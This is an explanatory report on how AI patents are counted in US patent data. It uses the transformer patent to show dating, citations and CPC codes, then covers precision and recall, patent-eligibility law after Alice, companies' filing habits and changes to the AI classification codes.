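# Measuring AI patenting and technology linkages with US patent data

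## What a US patent record contains

Economists have long used patent documents to study technological change. Patent offices publish them in much the same form every year, with dates, owners, technical codes and references to earlier work, so economists can count them to see which fields are growing and who works in them. Researchers and governments now count artificial intelligence (AI) patents to judge how fast the field is moving, and trace citations and shared codes between AI and other fields to judge how far it has spread.

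The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted 323,272 patents in 2025, according to the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS in *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). None of them has an official label identifying it as an AI patent. An "AI patent" is a patent document (a granted patent or a published application) that a stated method classifies as containing AI, so the number of AI patents depends on the method. One invention can produce both kinds of document.

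### From filing to grant

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A US patent normally lasts until twenty years after filing and applies only within the United States. In return for this right, the applicant must disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it.

Many applicants begin with a provisional application, a cheap filing that fixes an early date. The USPTO does not examine it, and it lapses after twelve months unless the applicant follows it with a full application. The full application contains a description, usually some drawings, and the claims, which are numbered sentences defining what others may not do without permission. The office normally publishes the full application eighteen months after the earliest filing date the applicant relies on, whether or not it has examined the application.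 Applicants who do not seek protection abroad can opt out, and their inventions then become public only if the office grants a patent.

An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether the claimed invention is new, non-obvious, useful and of a kind that can legally be patented. Applicants commonly receive at least one rejection and respond by arguing against it or narrowing their claims. The process ends in a grant or abandonment and can take years. In April 2026 the USPTO had about 777,000 unexamined applications, its smallest backlog in two years but still more than two years' worth of grants. The most recent years in any patent data set are therefore incomplete.

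### The transformer patent as an example

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper by Google researchers dated June 12, introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. Google had made its first patent filing on the design twenty days earlier. That filing led to US patent 10,452,978 and then to a second patent, 10,719,764. The second shows more of how the patent system works because it is a continuation, a later application that keeps its parent's description and early date but makes different claims. Most of this chronology comes from the front page of the second patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), by Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues.

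| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 23, 2017 | First provisional application |
| August 4, 2017 | Second provisional application |
| May 23, 2018 | International application, which keeps the option of patents in many countries open |
| June 28, 2018 | Full US application (16/021,971) |
| November 2018 | Publication of the US application |
| September 3, 2019 | Filing of the continuation (16/559,392) |
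| October 22, 2019 | Grant of the first patent, 10,452,978 |
| December 26, 2019 | Publication of the continuation |
| July 21, 2020 | Grant of the second patent, 10,719,764 |

A researcher could assign the same invention to 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, depending on which date they use. Only the earliest filing date is close to when the work happened. The continuation became public less than four months after its filing because the eighteen-month wait for publication is counted from the earliest filing date, in May 2017.

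A later application, also titled *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), continues the chain through a third patent, 11,113,602. The invention therefore has at least six US patent documents, three grants and three published applications. It also has foreign counterparts, such as the Canadian patent that Google (2023) obtained more than six years after the first filing. Patent analysts call such a group a family. The family number listed in a record is not always enough to group documents correctly. One public copy of these records lists family number 62873574 for the 2020 patent and 1000005931315 for the 2022 application, although both go back to the same provisional filings.

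The 2020 patent has 18 claims. Claim 1 covers a system of computers, claim 17 the storage media that hold the program, and claim 18 a method. All three protect a decoder, the half of the network that produces the output step by step while attending to what it has already produced. The other fifteen claims add details to claim 1. The abstract describes the encoder, the half that reads the input, so anyone who labelled the patent from its abstract would correctly classify it as AI but misidentify what it protects. A keyword search of the title, abstract and claims for "transformer" or "artificial intelligence" would miss the patent, since neither term occurs in them.

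Patent lawyers also write for breadth. The 2017 paper presents a network that uses neither recurrence nor convolution, two older ways of processing sequences and images. In the patent, Shazeer and colleagues leave both out only "in some cases". They suggest using the network for translation, speech recognition, image captioning and predicting treatments from medical records. A text search for medical AI would therefore find the patent even if nobody had built a medical product. The paper reports a translation score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while the patent's summary claims state-of-the-art results without giving a score. Without scores, it would be hard to measure progress in performance from such documents.

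The front page lists eight inventors and gives Google LLC as both the applicant and the assignee, which is the legal owner at the time of grant. Separate ownership records would show a later sale.

The transformer patent by Shazeer and colleagues cites only one US patent document, their own application from 2018, so a researcher who followed only patent-to-patent citations would connect it to no one else's work. The remaining 41 references are other publications, of which the examiner cited 6 and the applicant cited 35. All six of the examiner's entries repeat works on the applicant's list, though one has a misspelt title that would defeat exact matching. Five of the applicant's entries are official reports and letters from patent authorities, which leaves 30 distinct research works.

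### How a CPC symbol is built

The second transformer patent carries three codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), the hierarchical system that the US and European patent offices run jointly: G06N 3/08, G06N 3/04 and G06N 3/0454. Each code narrows from left to right. G is the section (physics), G06 is the class (computing and counting), and G06N is the subclass, which USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) titles "computing arrangements based on specific computational models". The number before the slash gives the main group, here 3/00, which covers models that imitate biology. The digits after the slash give the subgroup, such as 3/02 for neural networks, 3/04 for their architecture and 3/08 for learning methods.

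The digits do not show how the subgroups nest. Architecture (3/04) and learning methods (3/08) both belong under neural networks (3/02), while genetic models (3/12) are a separate branch at the same level as neural networks. A program therefore needs the published scheme to collect all neural-network patents, because cutting the symbols off at a fixed length will not work. It also needs the right edition, because the offices revise the codes. For example, the Canadian transformer patent carries G06N 3/045, for combinations of networks, where the US patent of 2020 has 3/0454.

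G06N leaves out some inventions that use AI. The USPTO instructs that inventions which merely use a neural network, without describing the network itself, should receive codes only in their field of application, so a hearing aid with an ordinary neural network inside may have no G06N code. The subclass also includes computing with DNA molecules, which many people would not call AI.

Codes also differ in their role. Invention codes describe what is new in the document, including what the claims cover. Additional codes mark other technical content that might help a later searcher, such as a component that the description discusses but the inventor did not invent. Suppose a patent on a weed-killing robot has an invention code in agriculture and an additional code in machine learning. A study that uses only invention codes places it in agriculture, while a study that uses all codes also records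 a link between agriculture and AI. Both approaches are defensible, but using all codes will find more spread of AI from the same documents.

### Public data files

Researchers mostly work from tables, and nearly all of these come from two public sources. The first is the USPTO's bulk data, which contains the full text and bibliographic details of patents and applications. The office distributes it through its Open Data Portal. USPTO's *Open Data Portal launches in February* scheduled the opening for February 12, 2025, when the portal replaced older systems for bulk files and examination records.

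PatentsView, also from the USPTO, is a research database built from those files. Raw patent records have no reliable identifier for people or firms, so one inventor may appear under several spellings. PatentsView's algorithms estimate which names refer to the same person or organisation (disambiguation). They also sort out the roles of inventor, applicant and assignee, which US law changed in 2011. Granted patents and published applications come in separate files, with the claims and descriptions in large text tables. The USPTO warns that PatentsView data are not the official record. Users also have to read the column definitions. PatentsView's *Endpoint Dictionary*, for example, defines "patent_year" as the year of grant, which puts the second transformer patent in 2020.

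Access to PatentsView changed in 2026. In late February its team took down the user forum and the link for requesting access to the API, which programs use to query the database. *Breaking Release of the patentsview R Package* (2026), from rOpenSci, a group that maintains research software, called the API's future uncertain. On March 20 the USPTO (2026) moved PatentsView to the Open Data Portal and paused search, the API and visualizations, promising to restore them in updated forms. Downloads continued, and in May the USPTO's *PatentsView releases Q4 2025 data update* (2026) extended coverage to December 31, 2025. Since June 18 the USPTO has required an account to use the portal. By November a private substitute for the API was available, according to IPWatchdog's press release *PatentRef* (2026). This suggests that some users still had programs written for the old API.

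None of these files has an AI column. The USPTO publishes AI labels separately, for 13.2 million documents from 1976 through 2023, in *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* (2021).

### Precision and recall

Any labelling method wrongly labels some documents as AI and misses some that do contain AI. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 documents.

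| | Contains AI | Does not contain AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled AI | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not labelled AI | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of documents labelled as AI that are AI, which here is 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of all AI documents that the method finds, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because AI documents are rare in the data, so a method that labelled none of them would still be 90% accurate. This method labels 940 of 1,000 documents correctly, or 94%, but misses 40 of the 100 AI documents.

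The two figures together show how far a count is off:

true number = labelled number × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the raw count by precision and dividing by recall gives 80 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 100. The raw count of 80 is therefore a fifth too low. Without the 20 false labels, which offset half of the 40 misses, it would have been 60. This correction requires recall, so it is not possible for a study that reports only precision.

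### Three tests of reliability

To check whether the measure captures AI, somebody has to define AI and then read a sample of labelled and unlabelled documents to estimate precision and recall. The sample must include unlabelled documents because any AI documents the method missed are among them. The result also depends on the readers, who may disagree over cases like the hearing aid, where AI is one bought-in part.

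A method can do well on that test with recent patents and still produce counts that aren't comparable across years. New codes and new vocabulary can cause this, but it can also happen when the method's error rates stay the same. The method in the table finds 60% of AI documents and wrongly labels 20 in every 900 of the others as AI. In an earlier year when only 10 of 1,000 documents contained AI, it would find 6 of them and wrongly label 22 others, giving a count of 28 and a precision of 21%. Between the two years, the labelled count rises from 28 to 80, slightly less than threefold, while the true number rises tenfold. Checking for this problem requires separate samples from early and late years, because a single precision figure for the whole period hides it.

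The remaining test is whether different methods label the same documents, which requires comparing their lists document by document as well as their totals. If two methods each label 80 documents but have only 50 in common, their totals match, but they agree on fewer than half of the 110 documents they label between them. Close agreement is weaker evidence if the methods have a component in common. For example, two methods that both start from G06N codes will tend to miss the same documents, such as the hearing aid.

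The same tests apply to measures of links between fields. For citations, validity depends on whether a reference reflects knowledge that the inventors used. The transformer patent cites only one patent document, which is a reason to check this early.

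## Which AI inventions reach the patent record

Even a labelling method with perfect recall would miss AI inventions that have no patent document. An invention appears in a count of US patents only if its owner decides to file and an examiner accepts that it is a kind of invention that can be patented. Owners' filing habits and the eligibility rules examiners apply have both changed since 2014, but the tables most researchers use don't record these changes.

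### Patents, secrets and publication

The owner of a new AI method can patent it, keep it secret or publish it. A trade secret needs no filing and can last indefinitely, but it does not protect against a rival who independently develops the same method. Secrecy suits training methods because a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see how the company trained it. For the same reason, a patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because the owner would have trouble proving that a competitor was using it.

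Publishing a method without patenting it gives up exclusive rights but stops others from getting them, because the published method becomes prior art. US inventors can still file within a year of publishing their own work, whereas most other countries allow little or no delay. A company can therefore publish and patent the same invention, as Google did with the transformer. Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which gives other people the product itself but creates no patent document.

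Companies also file patents defensively, so that they can countersue if a competitor sues them. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only for defence, according to IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026). A defensive patent looks like any other in the data, so a company that starts filing defensively adds to the patent count even if its research has not changed.

### What AI companies file

The propensity to patent is the share of inventions that their owners try to patent. We can't calculate it from patent data alone, because the data include only inventions for which someone filed an application. Filing figures for well-known AI companies suggest how widely it varies. The table lists IFI's counts of US AI applications and, for the larger companies, the number of patents of all kinds they received in 2024. The patent totals come from NCSES's *Top patenting organizations at the USPTO* (2026),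 a federal statistical table.

| Owner | US AI applications, 2025 | US patents in all fields, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Samsung | 682 | 10,220 |
| Google | 671 | 2,191 |
| Microsoft | 585 | 1,717 |
| IBM | 460 | 2,466 |
| OpenAI | 27 | – |
| Anthropic | 7 | – |

IFI's counts probably cover applications that the USPTO published in 2025, many of which would have been filed in 2023 or 2024. IFI describes them as 2025 filings, but most applications filed that year were not yet public when the figures came out in July 2026, because of the eighteen-month wait for publication.

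Google has about 96 times as many applications as Anthropic, partly because it is a far larger company with many more products. IFI Claims, which sells patent data and advises investors to study patents before investing in AI companies, found no patents on DeepSeek's technology. Size cannot explain that absence, because by IFI's account the Chinese laboratory's model matched ChatGPT at a fraction of the investment. IFI also found no patents for xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, has said that "patents are for the weak". An IFI manager told Axios that some companies rely more heavily on trade secrets (*Patents for AI agents accelerate*, 2026).

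IFI's analysis gives no separate figure for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The laboratory files at least some applications through a separate legal entity, DeepMind Technologies, and IFI does not say whether its Google total includes them. If the total excludes them, adding a dozen would put Google ahead of Samsung in the table.

Annual applications also differ from accumulated holdings. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, counts generative AI patent families worldwide in *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. Google's parent company Alphabet has 1,083, Microsoft 865 and IBM 821. Alphabet filed 640 of its families (59%) in 2024 or 2025, while IBM filed 220 (27%). IBM's high rank therefore depends more on older filings than Alphabet's does, and a ranking by holdings would be slow to show a change in IBM's patenting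 policy.

### What patent claims leave out

Even a company that patents heavily will leave much of its AI out of its patent claims. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring artificial intelligence* that patented AI inventions exclude the data, skilled people and physical capital that AI systems need.

Training data are a collection of material, and a company can protect them by restricting access. It might patent a way of cleaning or generating data, but the patent would not show which data the company holds or how good they are. Model weights are also usually a poor subject for a patent claim. Competitors could easily avoid a patent on one exact set of several billion numbers by training the model slightly differently, and the owner would have to disclose the numbers. Companies mostly buy compute, the processing power used in training, and buying chips is not an invention,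 although a chip designer such as Nvidia can patent its designs.

Training know-how includes the order in which a team feeds in data, the settings that keep a long training run stable, and lessons from failed attempts. Some of it would qualify for a patent, but a team has little reason to disclose it when competitors cannot see it in the finished product.

The transformer patent, for example, claims the structure of a decoder. Two companies could build models on that structure, one with a thousand times the compute and much better data, and the models would differ enormously in ability. The patent record would still contain the same single invention in both cases. AI patent counts therefore track new designs and uses better than they track gains in ability from scale.

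### Alice and the 2019 guidance

A patent application must claim subject matter that is eligible under section 101 of the US patent statute. Courts have long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas from patenting. Machine learning inventions may be rejected as abstract ideas because a trained model is essentially a sequence of calculations.

In *Alice v. CLS Bank*, decided on June 19, 2014, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected patents on a computerised way of reducing the risk that one party to a financial trade fails to pay. Examiners and courts have since followed a two-step test of whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds enough to turn the idea into a patent-eligible application. Running the idea on an ordinary computer does not add enough. *Alice* did not concern machine learning, but examiners could readily cite it against claims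 that amounted to mathematics on a general-purpose machine.

The USPTO softened its application of the test twice. A memorandum in April 2018, named after the *Berkheimer* case, required examiners to support any finding that the extra elements of a claim were conventional. Guidance in January 2019 went further by limiting abstract ideas to three groups, including mathematical concepts. Even a claim within those groups could pass if it put the idea to a "practical application", according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. A machine-learning claim could therefore contain mathematics and still be eligible, provided that it used the mathematics to improve a technology.

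No court decision had required this change. In *Sixteen Years of §101*, the law professor Dennis Crouch (2026) emphasises that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, does not defer to the guidance. A patent that an examiner allows under the office's rules can still be held invalid in court, but it stays in the grant files, so a count of grants reflects the examiners' standard.

### The USPTO's study of Alice

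*Adjusting to Alice*, a study by USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero (2020), measured how these changes affected examination. It compared 33 "Alice-affected" technology classes, which had patents that had gone to court over abstract ideas, with 382 classes that had not appeared in any eligibility case on the USPTO's list. The 33 classes held a third of the applications. For each application, the economists recorded whether the examiner's first decision included an eligibility rejection.

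| | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alice-affected classes | 21.11% | 28.34% | +7.23 points |
| Other classes | 5.42% | 6.18% | +0.76 points |

The eligibility rejection rate rose by 6.47 percentage points more in the affected classes than in the others. This subtraction, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that raised rejections in all classes at once. Adjusting for the month, the technology class, the individual examiner and the number and length of the claims, using about 1.03 million applications, lowered the estimate to 4.66 points. The headline figure of 31% comes from a month-by-month version of the analysis and is relative to the starting rate. By December 2015, affected applications were 31% more likely to receive an eligibility rejection than just before *Alice*, after subtracting the change in the other classes. Rejections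 for lack of novelty, for obviousness and for unclear claims showed no similar jump, which supports the view that *Alice* was the cause.

The ruling also made examiners less consistent with one another, so an application's outcome depended more on which examiner reviewed it. Toole and Pairolero calculated each examiner's rejection rate and found that these rates varied 26% more within a class in the eighteen months after *Alice*.

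The 2018 memorandum lowered the chance of a rejection by 1.57 percentage points and had no clear effect on consistency. The 2019 guidance lowered it by 11.6 percentage points. A year later, rejections were 25% less likely, and variation among examiners was down 44%. The USPTO (2020) concluded on its summary page for the study that the two documents had largely reversed the effects of *Alice*.

Toole and Pairolero placed class 706, the artificial intelligence class in the old US classification, in the comparison group because it had not come up in the court cases. The affected group does include image analysis, speech and language processing, and databases, where much applied AI belongs, but it also includes drilling, elevators and some organic chemistry. The 4.66 points are an average over this mixed group, so they do not measure the effect of *Alice* on AI patents.

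These estimates also do not measure lost patents, since applicants can overcome a first rejection. Toole and Pairolero kept only applications filed before each change, so lawyers could not have drafted them to avoid the new rule. This helps separate examiners' behaviour from applicants' responses, but it excludes owners who saw the new rule and decided not to file.

Examiners' behaviour has also changed without a new rule. Crouch counted eligibility rejections in several million office decisions from 2010 to early 2026. The rejection rate jumped after *Alice*, fell steeply after the 2019 guidance and rose gradually from 2021, although the written guidance stayed the same. A shift towards riskier kinds of application did not explain the rise. Crouch later found that the data had missed some rejections, partly because the USPTO's bulk data had dropped them, and published a correction, *Revisiting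 Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction* (2026). The direction of these changes is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

### Recentive, Desjardins and the changes of 2026

The Federal Circuit first applied the *Alice* test to machine-learning patents on April 18, 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. The court held that four Recentive patents on using machine learning to schedule television broadcasts were ineligible. Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025) reports that, under the ruling, a claim fails if it only applies established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data. Repeated training and real-time updating did not make the claims eligible because the court considered both inherent to machine learning. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025,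 as reported in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The USPTO was moving in the other direction. In August 2025 it told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only when ineligibility was more likely than not, according to Dykema's *AI and Software Patents in 2025*. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned an application from Google's DeepMind Technologies for training one model on a series of tasks without "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills as the model learns new ones. In March the office's appeal board had found the claims ineligible on its own initiative. On September 26 a review panel led by the new USPTO director, John Squires, threw out that rejection and called it "troubling", according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025).

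The panel accepted that the claims contained a mathematical concept but found them eligible because they improved how the model itself worked, for example by preserving earlier skills and using less storage. The application had gone from ineligible to eligible in about six months with no change in the invention. The office made the decision binding on its examiners and board in November, and Kim's *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025) added it to the examiners' manual in December. DeepMind still had no patent, because the panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Eyes on AI*).

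*Recentive* and *Desjardins* are compatible in principle. An applicant who improves machine learning can get a patent, and one who only applies it in a new setting probably cannot. Two events in 2026 did not change this distinction. In *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, decided on July 7, the Federal Circuit rejected claims on analysing orthodontic images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* describes the decision as an extension of *Recentive* to image analysis. The opinion is not binding precedent and sets no general rule against deep-learning patents, according to Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026). On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more eligibility cases about computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

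The clearest response within the USPTO came from the appeal board. Borella and DeGroft (2026) reviewed 977 eligibility appeals from 2025 and found that the board upheld 88.3% of examiners' rejections in the first three quarters and 75.4% in the last. In the division that handles computer architecture and software, it upheld 48.3% in the last quarter, compared with 75% to 86% in earlier years. But Crouch found only a small decline in examiners' own rejections in the first months under Squires. A change confined to a few hundred appeals would hardly affect a count of all US grants.

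Applicants may get further help from sworn declarations giving evidence that an invention is eligible. Squires updated the guidance on these declarations on April 30, 2026, according to *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026). Any effect on grants would take time to appear.

### How counts move while invention stays the same

Suppose that AI researchers make 1,000 inventions every year. The number of patents is 1,000 times the share of inventions for which owners file applications, times the share of those applications that examiners grant.

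| | Inventions | Filed | Granted, of those filed | Patents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 300 |
| Owners keep more secret | 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 240 |
| Examiners become more lenient | 1,000 | 50% | 75% | 375 |
| Both changes together | 1,000 | 40% | 75% | 300 |

More secrecy lowers the count by a fifth, and more lenient examination raises it by a quarter. When both happen, the count stays at 300, so neither change is visible in it. A researcher who knew only the totals could conclude that invention had declined, grown or stayed the same, even though its rate was the same in every case.

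Comparing applications with grants helps separate the causes. A change in examination affects applications already in the queue, so grants can rise while applications stay flat. A move towards secrecy lowers applications before it lowers grants. But examination can also affect the number of applications, because an owner who expects a rejection may not file.

Eligibility law can also change the apparent spread of AI. Suppose that, of the 500 inventions filed at the starting point, 200 improve machine learning itself and 300 apply it in fields such as farming or dentistry. If examiners grant 60% of each group, there are 120 patents on machine learning and 180 on its applications, so applications make up 60% of the total. If examiners instead enforce *Recentive* strictly and grant only 40% of the applied inventions, there are 120 patents of each kind, and the share falls to 50%. AI would appear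 to be spreading less, even though people were applying it just as widely. Lawyers could partly hide the change by describing a dental invention as an improvement in model training.

### Comparisons within a firm or field

Researchers who use patent counts can reasonably reply that large companies have patent departments with budgets and routines, so the share of inventions they file may stay steady. If a company applies for patents on about half of its inventions every year, its filings grow at about the same rate as its inventions. Companies in the same field also face the same eligibility rules in the same year, so a change in the law should not greatly distort the comparison between them.

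IBM is a useful case because few companies have patented heavily for longer. Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks companies by their computing and AI patents, credited IBM with 5,176 in 2021 and 2,534 in 2023, a fall of 51%. Over the same period, Samsung's count fell by under 3%, from 1,919 to 1,871, and Microsoft's fell by 26%, from 1,622 to 1,207. The website doesn't explain the declines. A general slowdown at the USPTO would have hit Samsung too, and IBM's researchers are unlikely to have become half as inventive in two years. IBM more likely decided to file fewer applications. Because grants lag behind filings, it would have made that decision some time before the number of grants fell.

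The assumption that patenting habits stay steady therefore looks reasonable for Samsung in those years but fails for IBM. It also fails for young companies. IFI found fewer than five OpenAI patents, then counted 27 US applications about two years later, and a rise from so few could easily come from hiring patent lawyers.

The share of a company's patents that involve AI is a more reliable measure than the number of AI patents. If IBM halves its filing in every field, its AI count halves but its AI share stays the same. The share can still mislead when a company changes its policy for AI alone, such as by keeping language-model training secret while still patenting chips. For Anthropic, with seven applications, one filing more or less would change the annual count by 14%, so neither measure is very informative.

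## How AI classification codes are assigned and revised

The USPTO uses classification codes to send each application to an examiner with the right background, and examiners use them to find earlier patents on the same subject. Both uses work best when the codes match current technology, so the US and European offices revise the scheme several times a year and move old documents to new codes. Researchers who count patents to measure growth, a use the codes were not designed for, need each code to mean the same thing in every year. Classification drift is change over time in which codes exist, what they cover and how people assign them. It can make AI patenting appear to start, surge or collapse when it did not.

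### Who assigns the codes

Two private contractors assign the first CPC codes to all incoming US applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's audit *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023). Their contracts allow an error rate of 10%, but from March 2021 to December 2022 one company averaged 19% and the other 27%, and both were close to 30% in the last month. The USPTO still accepted the work because sending it back would have delayed examination. Examiners are responsible for correcting the codes before the office grants a patent.

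Codes on granted patents should therefore be more reliable than codes on published applications. Applications are often published before examination, when their codes may still be the contractor's uncorrected ones. Some researchers use applications for recent years because grants arrive late, but this probably also gives them noisier codes. It is hard to say how much noisier the codes are for AI, because the auditors' rates cover all technologies and average several kinds of error, so they cannot be converted into the precision or recall of any one code.

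Examiners sometimes have reasons to dispute a code that have little to do with its accuracy. In October 2020 the USPTO began routing applications by the CPC codes that describe something in the claims, which it marks with a "C-star", so adding or removing a marker could send an application to a different examiner. The Office of Inspector General looked at 87,384 disputed items and found that examiners had given no explanation for 8,580 of them. In 17 applications with more than four disputes each, staff had sometimes removed a code and later put it back, or added one and later removed it. The auditors chose groups of examiners with many disputes, so these cases are not typical. After complaints from examiners, the USPTO paused the new routing in August 2022 and went back to routing by the old US classes.

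The USPTO introduced a machine-learning tool for the claim markers in December 2020. Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon (2025), in *The evolving boundary of green technology*, note that algorithms now do much of the classification of patents worldwide. Updating such a tool could change how often a code appears even if the published scheme stayed the same.

When an invention has both a US and a European application, codes from the European Patent Office (EPO) can also appear on the US document in the shared database. The USPTO's data files record which office assigned each code, so a researcher can check how much of a count depends on European classifiers. Inventions with a European counterpart have usually been reviewed a second time, so they have more chances to receive an AI code than inventions filed only in the United States.

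### How documents move to new codes

The two offices announce each revision in a Notice of Changes, which marks every affected code with a letter. N means the code is new, D means it is deleted, C means some of its documents will move to other codes, and M means its wording has changed but its documents will stay where they are.

The simplest kind of revision moves every document in a deleted code to a single new code, without anyone having to read them. USPTO's *CPC* (2019), a list of the changes made that January, includes one such transfer, for beard-softening devices, from A45D 2027/006 to A45D 27/003. The old code's whole history is immediately available under the new one.

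Splitting a code is slower because somebody has to read each document to decide where it belongs. Until that work is complete, the scheme carries warnings. Quantum computing, which shares subclass G06N with AI, is one example. EPO and USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1762* (2025) reprints the warnings for five quantum subgroups, including one that G06N 10/20 was "incomplete pending reclassification of documents from group G06N 10/00". The parent group, G06N 10/00, had a warning that it was "impacted by reclassification" into the five subgroups. A count of only G06N 10/20 during that time would have missed the older patents not yet moved from the parent group.

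The notice deleted these warnings on May 1, 2025. WIPO's *IPC (2025.01), Section G* (2025) shows that the quantum subgroups entered the International Patent Classification (IPC), the worldwide system that the CPC extends, in January 2022. If the CPC adopted them in the same month, as it usually does with international changes, the sorting took three years and four months.

Contractors also do reclassification work. Between March 2017 and February 2023, four companies worked on 107 projects, with average error rates from 11.9% to 28.2%. The USPTO is stricter with this work than with new applications and rejects any batch with an error rate above 10%, so errors cause delays. It rejected and rechecked batches at least five times on a third of the projects, and 22% of projects finished late. The Office of Inspector General also found that the USPTO had given 88% of the projects to the lowest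 bidder.

Researchers can check whether a code is still being reclassified by looking for a warning beside it in the current CPC scheme. According to USPTO's *Compilation of Changes to the CPC Scheme Between 2021.08 and 2022.01* (2022), a project number ending in "-F", such as the quantum notice's RP0762-F, means reclassification is complete.

### The AI revisions from 1998 to 2026

| Date | Change |
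|---|---|
| 1998 | The USPTO creates class 706 for artificial intelligence in the old US system |
| 2013–2015 | The CPC takes over from the US classes, with core AI methods mainly in G06N |
| January 2019 | Machine learning moves from G06N 99/005 to the new group G06N 20/00 |
| January 2022 | Image and video recognition moves from G06K 9/00 to the new subclass G06V |
| January 2023 | General pattern recognition moves to G06F 18/00, and G06N 3 gains new neural-network groups |
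| January 2025 | Natural-language queries in dialogue get their own code, G06F 16/33295 |
| May 2025 | The offices finish sorting the quantum patents in G06N 10 |
| January and August 2026 | The offices reword some titles in image recognition and robotics |

Class 706 included machine learning, neural networks and reasoning with uncertainty. The USPTO began assigning CPC codes in 2013 and made the CPC its main system in 2015, although in 2023 it was still paying contractors to assign the old classes for routing. Each patent had one main class under the old system, based on its broadest claim, but can have many codes under the CPC. A count of patents with 706 as their main class is therefore defined more narrowly than a count of patents with any G06N code, and joining the two counts around 2014 would show growth that comes partly from the change of rules.

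The early CPC also reflected an older idea of AI. An undated earlier edition of the USPTO definitions lists G06N 5/00 as "Artificial Intelligence". The current edition uses the same group for knowledge-based models, such as expert systems built on human-written rules. The earlier edition put "learning systems in general" at G06N 99/005, in a group for subject matter that fit nowhere else in the subclass. A researcher who built a code list from the titles alone could have included expert systems and missed machine learning.

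According to WIPO, machine learning got its own main group, G06N 20/00, in January 2019, along with subgroups for kernel methods (20/10) and ensemble learning, which combines several models (20/20). In April 2021, IPWatchdog's *Why the Patent Classification System Needs an Update* quoted a warning that G06N 20/00 was still "impacted by reclassification" into both subgroups. So more than two years after the change, some patents on kernel methods were still under the general code. This delay does not affect a count of the whole G06N 20 group, but it distorts comparisons between types of machine learning.

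The 2022 revision affected many more AI applications. The old group G06K 9/00 had covered the reading of printed characters, fingerprint matching and general pattern recognition methods. The new subclass G06V took over images and video, with separate main groups for scenes, for documents and characters, and for people and animals. Within it, G06V 10/70 covers image recognition that uses pattern recognition or machine learning, and the USPTO tells classifiers to use this group (or its neighbour for extracting image features) whatever the application. A face-recognition patent may therefore get both a code for faces and a code for the learning method. General methods not tied to images stayed in G06K 9/00 until 2023, when they moved to G06F 18/00. A count based only on G06K 9/00 would therefore fall in both 2022 and 2023.

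In January 2023, new groups under G06N 3 separated types of neural network that the scheme had grouped together. Convolutional networks (used mainly on images), autoencoders, generative networks and simple feedforward networks now have their own codes. All of these types existed before the codes did. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s and had dominated image recognition for about a decade, but a chart of the codes printed on patents would show them first appearing in 2023.

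International codes have the same problem, but with different dates. Patent Classification Explorer's *G06N 3/08 Learning methods*, an unofficial guide, dates the IPC code for backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, to 2023. The CPC had a code for it years earlier. Comparing US patents by CPC code with foreign patents by IPC code could therefore wrongly suggest that other countries discovered backpropagation much later. The official table linking the two systems was also briefly incomplete. In December 2022, the two offices' joint website announced that the CPC would adopt most of the international changes in January, but that the table would not be complete until the February edition (Cooperative Patent Classification, 2022).

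Some later changes affect language-model patents. Cooperative Patent Classification's *CPC Notice of Changes 1679* (2025) split G06F 16/3329, the code for natural-language queries, by adding a code beneath it for queries in dialogue, which would suit many chatbot inventions. The new code exists only in the CPC. A list that includes G06F 16/3329 but not the codes beneath it would miss chatbot patents from January 2025, when companies were filing more of them.

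Other changes should not affect counts. EPO and USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1863* (2026) changed the titles of 94 codes, including G06V 20/635 for text laid over video. Nearly all these titles contain the word "program" or "programme", so the offices were probably making the spelling consistent. In August, Cooperative Patent Classification's *CPC Notice of Changes 1923* (2026) reworded titles in B25J, the subclass for robots and other manipulators. Both notices mark such entries with an M. A researcher who monitors the scheme can skip these and focus on entries marked C, D or N.

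### Printed codes and current codes

The codes on a granted patent's front page never change. Patent offices keep a separate record of each patent's codes and update it after every revision. PatentsView distributes both, in one table of codes "at issue" and another of "current" codes. Readers of a study that uses CPC codes from PatentsView therefore need to know which table the codes came from.

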